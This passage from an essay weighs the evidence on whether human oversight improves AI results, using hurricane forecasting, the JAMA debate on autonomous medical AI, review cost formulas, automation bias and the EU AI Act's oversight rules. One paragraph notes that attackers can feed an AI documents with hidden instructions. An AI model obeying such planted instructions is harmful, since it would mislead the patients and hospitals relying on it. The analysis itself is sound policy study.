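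Still, the inference should eventually hold for a task like chess. All the relevant facts are on the board, so the person has no private information, and the rules don't change. People were left with choosing between programs, and developers could automate that too. Cowen notes that choosing has become useful again, because programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero work on quite different principles, but a program now makes the choice.

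### An AI that beat the official hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's track and intensity (the speed of its strongest winds) every six hours, up to five days ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted tracks more accurately than the official forecasts through September 6, by as much as 30% at five days. The model did better at most lead times for the second season in a row. The model and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on intensity.

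The official hurricane forecast already combines the work of human forecasters and models, so a model that beats it has not beaten people working alone. Forecasters consult many models, and eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) says that these have included DeepMind's since 2025. Weather Underground noted that in the 2017 season the official track rarely departed much from an average of the leading models.

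The forecasters could consult DeepMind's model, and their realised added value over it was still negative for track accuracy. That is worse for them than an ordinary head-to-head loss, but it doesn't show that their judgment was to blame. They also drew on weaker models, and an automatic average of the same models might have done even worse.

The center's own evaluation of the 2025 season allows that comparison. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these average track errors, in nautical miles:

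| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 81 | 169 | 53 | 112 |
| DeepMind's model | 67 | 173 | 45 | 87 |
| Plain average of several models | 99 | 190 | 65 | 128 |
| Average weighted by past performance | 87 | 162 | 57 | 121 |

The forecasters beat the plain average in all four columns, by 11% to 19%, and the weighted average in three, which suggests they added something to the older models. But in 2025 they could also use DeepMind's model, a very good one that, according to eNCA, the center added to some of its automatic averages only in 2026. Over 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were only about as good as the best averages. An automatic average that included DeepMind's model might have matched or beaten the forecasters in 2025.

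Forecasters still had to decide how far to trust a new model and which of the old ones to distrust. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that five-day errors from the GFS, a leading American model, were the highest in 20 years. The official forecast is usually less accurate when the GFS does badly, but in 2025 it was more accurate than its five-year average. The weighted average had the smallest five-day error in the Atlantic. A formula that tracks recent performance can therefore replace much of the forecasters' judgment about which models to trust.

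The samples are also small. The five-day Atlantic figures come from 59 forecasts, many for the same few storms, so the official forecast's four-mile lead over DeepMind's model there means very little.

### Where forecasters do better

The forecasters' record is stronger on intensity. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official forecasts had smaller intensity errors than DeepMind's model at all eight lead times. In the Atlantic, the two were close.

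Cangialosi and colleagues also examined rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Official forecasts caught more of these episodes between 2023 and 2025 than any model they were compared with, and scored higher on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. This is some of the best evidence that forecasters add value, because these cases are among the hardest and most dangerous. But most of that period came before DeepMind's model was available.

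Forecasters also want their forecasts to be stable. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, which makes it hard to plan an evacuation, so the center adjusts its forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors overall than the official forecast, but its predictions jumped around far more. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

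Some of the model's lead in accuracy may therefore reflect a deliberate choice by the forecasters. That is a reason to judge the forecasters on consistency as well, but not necessarily to keep them. A program could also smooth out the jumps by averaging successive forecasts, so the official forecast should be compared with a smoothed version of the model.

### Why a weaker forecast can improve an average

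Forecasters could be less accurate than DeepMind's model and still improve on it, just as a weak model can improve an average of better ones. In *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding four early AI models to an average of six conventional ones for the storms of 2023. Each AI model, added on its own, reduced the average's track error by up to 5% at longer lead times. This included one that was clearly less accurate than the other three, although the improvement from that model wasn't statistically significant. Adding all four cut the five-day error by 11%.

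The conventional models calculate the physics of the atmosphere, while the AI models learn patterns from past weather. Because they work so differently, their errors are more likely to cancel out.

For intensity, however, adding the four AI models together made the average worse, because all four almost always predicted storms that were too weak. As with the social science forecasts that Byun and Wilder studied, the systematic error needed correcting first.

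To apply the same test to people, researchers would need forecasters' own estimates, recorded before they saw the AI's. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) instead used the written discussions that the center publishes with its forecasts. They trained models on storms from 2002 onward and tested them on those of 2022 and 2023. Models given 13 numerical measurements of each storm and its surroundings had an average error of 9.89 knots when predicting wind speed a day ahead. Adding the discussions lowered the error to 8.90 knots, a statistically significant 10% reduction.

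The discussions contain useful information, but it may not come from the forecasters' judgment. Forecasters describe what the other models predict, so the useful information may be those predictions. They also publish the discussions at least three hours after the time of the numerical data, which lets them include newer observations. Azizi and colleagues say that their analysis can't separate these sources. A stricter test would check whether the discussions still help when the numerical data include DeepMind's forecast and everything observed up to publication.

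### New observations and changing conditions

The extra three hours complicate that study, but they also point to an advantage that forecasters have and chess players lack, which is that new information keeps arriving during a storm. The center issues its forecast three hours after the starting time, but the GFS takes about four hours to finish, so forecasters use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. The early AI models could produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute, but they too had to wait for a conventional system to analyse the current state of the atmosphere.

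In the meantime, forecasters can look at the latest satellite images and measurements from aircraft flying into the storm. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, told AFP that AI makes the specialist "more important than ever", partly because an algorithm doesn't use this live data to judge a storm's structure. Brown has an obvious interest in saying so, but the delay does give forecasters information the AI lacks.

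It is harder to show how much forecasters gain from live data. The National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in effect, and the center believes this is because of extra observations, including those from aircraft. But the same observations improve the models, so the pattern doesn't isolate the forecasters' contribution. Their advantage also may not last if developers give AI models the live data directly, because the AI would then have more of the evidence that forecasters use.

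Changing conditions make the comparison less stable than in chess. The GFS went from one of the center's main guides to one of the least accurate in the Atlantic. Local 10 reports that the European weather centre's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025 but was worse on intensity than a forecast based only on past averages. It also reports that the model's developers introduced a correction in August 2026. Someone who relied on last year's ranking could easily trust the wrong model. Hurricane forecasters also have to wait for the next storm to test a new version, whereas chess programmers can run thousands of games.

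## Deciding whether to remove human oversight

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that AI alone is likely to do the thinking parts of medicine better than doctors, even doctors who use AI. They also expect that doctors who try to correct the AI will make its results worse. If they are right, hospitals should remove much of their human oversight, meaning any arrangement in which people can check, correct or stop an AI.

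### The case for AI without doctors

Emanuel and colleagues believe that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatments that follow guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Much of their evidence compares AI with physicians head to head. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite Microsoft's diagnosis study and another in which OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians, who worked on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%.

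But their case against oversight also relies on experiments with human-AI teams, which makes it much stronger than an inference from head-to-head results alone. They cite the meta-analysis of 106 experiments and the review of 52 clinical studies discussed earlier. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that they also cite the early trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They conclude that once an AI is better than people at a task, adding people makes the results worse. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) quotes the prediction that follows from this conclusion, that "as AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care."

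The first reason Emanuel and colleagues give is that people often distrust and override algorithmic advice. This tendency appeared in about 75% of studies on the subject and was strongest among experts. The second is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to correct it, as researchers have already seen among endoscopists.

The essay forecasts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some, and maybe many, of medicine's cognitive tasks by 2030. It acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies still found physicians as good as AI or better. It also makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

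Some of them would benefit if regulators took their advice. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI primary care company whose chief executive is his son Neal. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at a healthcare investment firm, and that a press release called the essay a "peer-reviewed study", although it is an opinion piece. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence, but they don't make the argument wrong, and the doctors' associations that oppose it have interests too.

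### From weaker teams to worse care

In the review of 106 experiments, when the AI outperformed humans, human-AI teams did worse on average than the AI alone. The review of 52 clinical studies found only that teams didn't outperform the AI, which suggests that doctors added little accuracy, but not that they reduced it.

A hospital that plans to show doctors a strong AI's output and let them make the final decision should take the first result seriously. But the 106 experiments hardly tested the alternatives, such as combining independent diagnoses by formula or showing doctors only the cases where the AI is unsure.

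Emanuel and colleagues also treat older studies inconsistently. According to epocrates, they dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the 106 team experiments all date from June 2023 or earlier. A newer AI would probably outperform people by more, making it harder for them to improve on its results, but people may also work better with newer systems. In the 2025 trial of a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate, physicians working with it nearly matched the AI alone.

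Another dispute is about who gathers the facts. The physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. Wachter cites a 2026 Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it read the written case. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that these laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms. They argue that a person who had the worst headache of their life would say so, and not just call it a bad headache.

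That criticism is fair, and they offer better evidence from Zeltzer's study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians, who had access to the AI's recommendations, then saw the patients and made their own. Reviewers rated the physicians' recommendations as worse than the AI's.

This is closer to real care than any written case, but it doesn't settle the matter, because physicians who had access to the recommendations may not have read them. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* also notes that the visits were for simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and that the physicians who rated the recommendations knew which ones came from the AI. In 21% of cases, the AI made no recommendation because its confidence was too low. Those patients would have had no treatment recommendation from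 an AI working alone, so the study is better evidence for dividing cases between AI and doctors than for removing doctors.

### How doctors replied

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people wouldn't today, but their preference is not evidence of whether a physician or a model would treat them better.

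Whyte had two better arguments. One, which the cardiologist Eric Topol also makes, was that some of the studies behind the essay were simulations. The other was that Emanuel may be right about the tasks but that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". A framework that the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians responsible for weighing competing risks against each patient's preferences and goals. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose different treatments, so there is no answer key for that choice. The accuracy studies mostly didn't measure this part of the work, which is a real gap, but it doesn't follow that doctors do it better than AI.

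On September 29, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Six physicians' organisations, including the AMA, responded the next day with a joint statement. Littrell (2026) reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* that the groups stressed physicians' training, understanding of each patient's circumstances and responsibility for the care they provide. In the statement, the groups didn't claim that doctors make an AI's decisions more accurate.

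*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* points out that decades of measuring processes in medicine, such as whether doctors follow guidelines, have shown that better processes don't always make patients healthier. Most of the studies behind the essay measure processes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan trial that Ranji uses as an example. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes during consultations. The officers saw 9,691 patients in 16 clinics. Officers with the model had 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After the researchers adjusted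 for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The process clearly improved, but it is unclear whether the outcome did. Failures were rare, which made a modest benefit hard to detect, and the researchers estimate that a study of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients. The trial also had no AI-alone group, so it can't show whether removing the officers would have helped or harmed patients.

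One finding even supports Emanuel's side, because it shows that the officers often failed to use good advice from the model. The model showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the model's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, and the experts considered the officers' responses justified in 28.4% of cases.

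Ranji wants comparisons involving real patients that measure health, safety and patients' experience. Emanuel also wants AI tested in real care and told Southwick that the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules is holding back such studies.

### When review pays

Emanuel told Southwick that if a future AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that the better the AI gets, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake.

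The formula for planted-error tests can check this once it includes how much harm each kind of error does. As before, *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors caught and *f* the false override rate. Let *H* be the average harm avoided by correcting an error and *K* the average harm caused by introducing one. If the reviewer's time is free, review pays when

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K*.

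Rearranging gives the highest false override rate that a team can tolerate:

*f* < *e* / (1 − *e*) × *c* × *H* / *K*.

The table shows this limit for a reviewer who catches 30% of errors.

| AI error rate | Both harms equal | Harm avoided is 10 times harm caused | Harm caused is 10 times harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 33% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

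Emanuel is right that the standard gets much stricter. If the harms are equal and the AI is right 99.9% of the time, this reviewer can wrongly override only about three in every 10,000 correct answers before doing more harm than good. Even for a reviewer who caught every error, the limit would be about ten.

Doctors in experiments have exceeded much looser limits on wrong overrides. In the knee MRI data, the radiologists corrected 66% of the simulated AI's errors but wrongly overrode 20% of its correct answers. At an AI error rate of 20%, wrongly overriding more than about 16% of correct answers would add more errors than those corrections removed.

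But the false override rate can change. Radiologists in the study of an AI that looks for blood clots rejected fewer of its findings as they gained experience with it, and a hospital can also change its rules for overrides. Suppose an AI has an error rate of 1%, and a doctor corrects 30% of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. In 10,000 cases, the doctor corrects 30 errors and introduces 99. Now suppose a second doctor must approve each override, and approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Together they correct 24 errors and introduce about 20, so review now does slightly more good than harm. The second doctor reviews only 129 of the 10,000 cases.

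The relative harm of the AI's and the reviewer's errors can matter as much as the error rate. If the AI's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are needless follow-up scans, a correct override may easily prevent ten times the harm that a wrong one causes. The tolerable rate of wrong overrides is then ten times what it would be if the harms were equal. If the AI correctly advises against an operation and the reviewer orders one anyway, that override may do more harm than a correct one would prevent. A hospital can reduce the harm from wrong overrides by letting a reviewer who disagrees with the AI order another test instead of changing the diagnosis.

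### The cost of the reviewer's time

Reviewers usually cost money, and Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in how people use software, makes this part of a broader case against human involvement. In *When Humans Add Negative Value* (2025), he argues that keeping a "human in the loop" should end or become much rarer because people already make AI's results worse on many analytical tasks. His examples include the fake hotel reviews discussed earlier and demand forecasting, where analysts adjust a good statistical forecast on a hunch.

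Nielsen's claim is narrower than the title suggests. Nielsen distinguishes judgment, or deciding how to do a task, from agency, or deciding what to do, and thinks the value of human judgment is falling quickly but human agency is still essential. Nielsen also accepts that human-AI teams do well at creative work and at some tasks where the person is the stronger member. But Nielsen goes too far in saying that teams consistently do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the person. In the stock-ordering game, teams did better than a language model that had narrowly outscored people working alone.

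Nielsen imagines an AI that is right 95% of the time at almost no expense and a team that is right 96% of the time but needs 30 minutes of expensive labour per case. Nielsen thinks an organisation would rightly choose full automation, but that depends on how much harm an error does. The team works 50 hours per 100 cases to prevent one more error, which comes to $5,000 at $100 an hour. Spending that to catch one more fake review would be wasteful, but spending it to prevent a missed tumour could easily be worth it.

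Human review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes by more than the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of errors, wrongly overrides 0.1% of correct answers, and spends three minutes on each case, which costs $5. Suppose also that both kinds of error are equally harmful. If the AI's error rate is 10%, review is worthwhile when an error costs more than about $170. If the error rate is 1%, the threshold rises to about $2,500. At 0.1%, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, so review isn't worthwhile even if it's free.

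These figures apply when someone reviews every case. If the hospital can identify a tenth of cases in which the AI's errors are concentrated, reviewing only those cases costs a tenth as much and prevents false overrides in the rest.

### What average accuracy misses

Wachter compares doctors to hotel doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may later find that the doorman did much more than open the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doctor in the loop, unlike keeping a doorman, might cause deaths. So a hospital has to identify what else its doctors do and weigh it against any loss of accuracy from keeping them in the loop.

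In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list the roles a person may have in an automated decision. Besides correcting errors, a person may keep things running when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, take responsibility, or slow the process down. The list also includes "warm body" roles, in which a person stays involved mainly to preserve a human job.

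Average accuracy counts every error equally, so it can hide rare, severe errors. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 prescriptions and gets 100 wrong, of which 99 are trivial and one is a tenfold overdose. A pharmacist who stops the overdose but introduces five trivial errors lowers the average accuracy of the prescriptions but may save a life. The break-even rule accounts for severity if the hospital applies it separately to each kind of error. In this example, it would probably favour reviewing only high doses of dangerous drugs.

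**Attacks and unfamiliar cases.** An AI's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack, because an attacker looks for inputs that it handles badly, such as a document with hidden instructions. Medical Economics notes that the *JAMA* essay acknowledges unpredictable behaviour in adversarial tests. Past accuracy is also a poor guide to how the AI will perform on a new disease or with a new scanner. A doctor who can examine the patient has a separate source of evidence, although that helps only if the doctor uses it.

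If 500 hospitals use the same AI, they share its blind spot, so everyone taking a particular drug might get the wrong dose, even if the AI is more accurate on average than doctors. The mistakes of 500 doctors with different blind spots would be scattered among many kinds of patient. But a shared error is also easier to find and fix. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty decision. If reviewers recognise the fault only 30% of the time, they need to check about 1,000 decisions to have the same chance of catching it. A company that makes 100,000 decisions a week could therefore probably detect the fault by checking 1% of them.

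Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose controls for withholding, downgrading or suspending an AI's actions when the conditions that made them acceptable no longer hold. Someone who never reviews individual cases can still use these controls, but after a shutdown, other people have to do the AI's work. Emanuel agrees that hospitals will need skilled doctors in case a power outage or cyberattack takes the computers offline. If doctors lose skills they don't practise, a hospital that automates routine diagnosis will have to pay separately for doctors to keep practising it, and an accuracy comparison doesn't include that expense.

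The physicians Parsons and Rodman accept in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that doctors must still be accountable for treatment decisions, because AI can't accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). This is a strong reason for someone to be accountable, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve every decision, because a hospital or developer could also take legal responsibility for what its AI does. Making doctors accountable for decisions they have no time to check would give patients someone to blame without making their care safer.

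Liability rules can make doctors worse reviewers. Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, explained that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care risks liability if the patient is harmed. If the advice is right and the patient does well, nobody sues, but the doctor gains no legal protection from having followed it. A cautious doctor therefore has a reason to reject unusual but correct advice, which raises the false override rate.

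### Requiring a human without checking

It is also a mistake to assume that a person's presence makes an AI safer. Crootof and colleagues call one version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm does something badly and that people can do it better, so they add a person to the process. But a person who is good at a task alone may be bad at it when working with an AI, for example because the AI's answer influences them or they have only seconds to respond.

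People overseeing an AI can be misled by its errors. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers. Each worked through six written cases. Physicians with access to accurate AI advice throughout averaged 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a test result that the physicians had never received.

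Part of that gap may reflect the lack of good help on three cases, since the trial had no group without AI. The other experiment avoids this problem because it also measured clinicians' unaided accuracy. Its 457 US clinicians were supposed to be the safeguard against a faulty AI, but when they saw predictions from a systematically biased one, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level.

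Working conditions can weaken oversight further. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises work by Nicholson Price, one of Crootof's co-authors. Price warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice and ignore evidence against it, will keep affecting clinicians under pressure even as they learn more about AI. Heavy workloads also leave them little time for careful checks, especially in poorly funded hospitals.

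In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined more than 40 government policies that required some form of human oversight. The evidence suggested that people often couldn't do what the policies expected of them, so Green argued that the policies could make a flawed algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. He proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and the public could then review the agency's case.

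This burden of proof is sensible, and it applies equally to removing people. An agency that wants to drop human review should show what happens without it, for example by randomly skipping it in some low-risk cases.

### What the law requires

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

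These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*. The delay is 16 months for the Annex III uses and 12 months for the products.

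Article 14 does more than require a human overseer. It requires effective oversight and names automation bias as a reason oversight fails. But being aware of automation bias may not prevent it, as the trained physicians in Pakistan found. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the law should only require awareness instead of regulating the risk itself, and calls for the technical standards under the Act to reflect research on how people work with AI. Article 14 also doesn't require developers to compare results with and without the overseer. A company could therefore give its staff clear instructions, good displays and a stop button and still not know whether the staff correct more errors than they introduce.

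The Act requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separate confirmation is a better safeguard than one person approving another's decision, but both people still know that the system has found a match. If it has picked out someone who looks very similar to the suspect, both may make the same mistake.

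Some American proposals go in the other direction. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, discuss a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe medicine without human sign-off, and ask whether regulators should license such systems. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI system in Utah already prescribes to patients without a physician's involvement, and that physicians have warned this could endanger patients. The US Food and Drug Administration has also discussed assessing generative AI devices similarly to physicians. Like Green's proposal, licensing would move much of the oversight from individual decisions to the system as a whole. But a licensing exam based on written cases would have the same weaknesses as the studies in the *JAMA* essay.

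A hospital can choose a level of AI oversight for each action in its workflow. Liu and Liu set out five levels, from AI that only provides information to AI that manages care and adapts as it goes. The most important boundary is between the third level, where a clinician must approve each order the AI prepares, and the fourth, where the AI can act within set limits without approval for each case. The same AI might renew a routine prescription alone but need approval to change a dose. Liu and Liu would tie each level to evidence from where the AI is used, and they consider it acceptable for some tasks never to move to a higher level.
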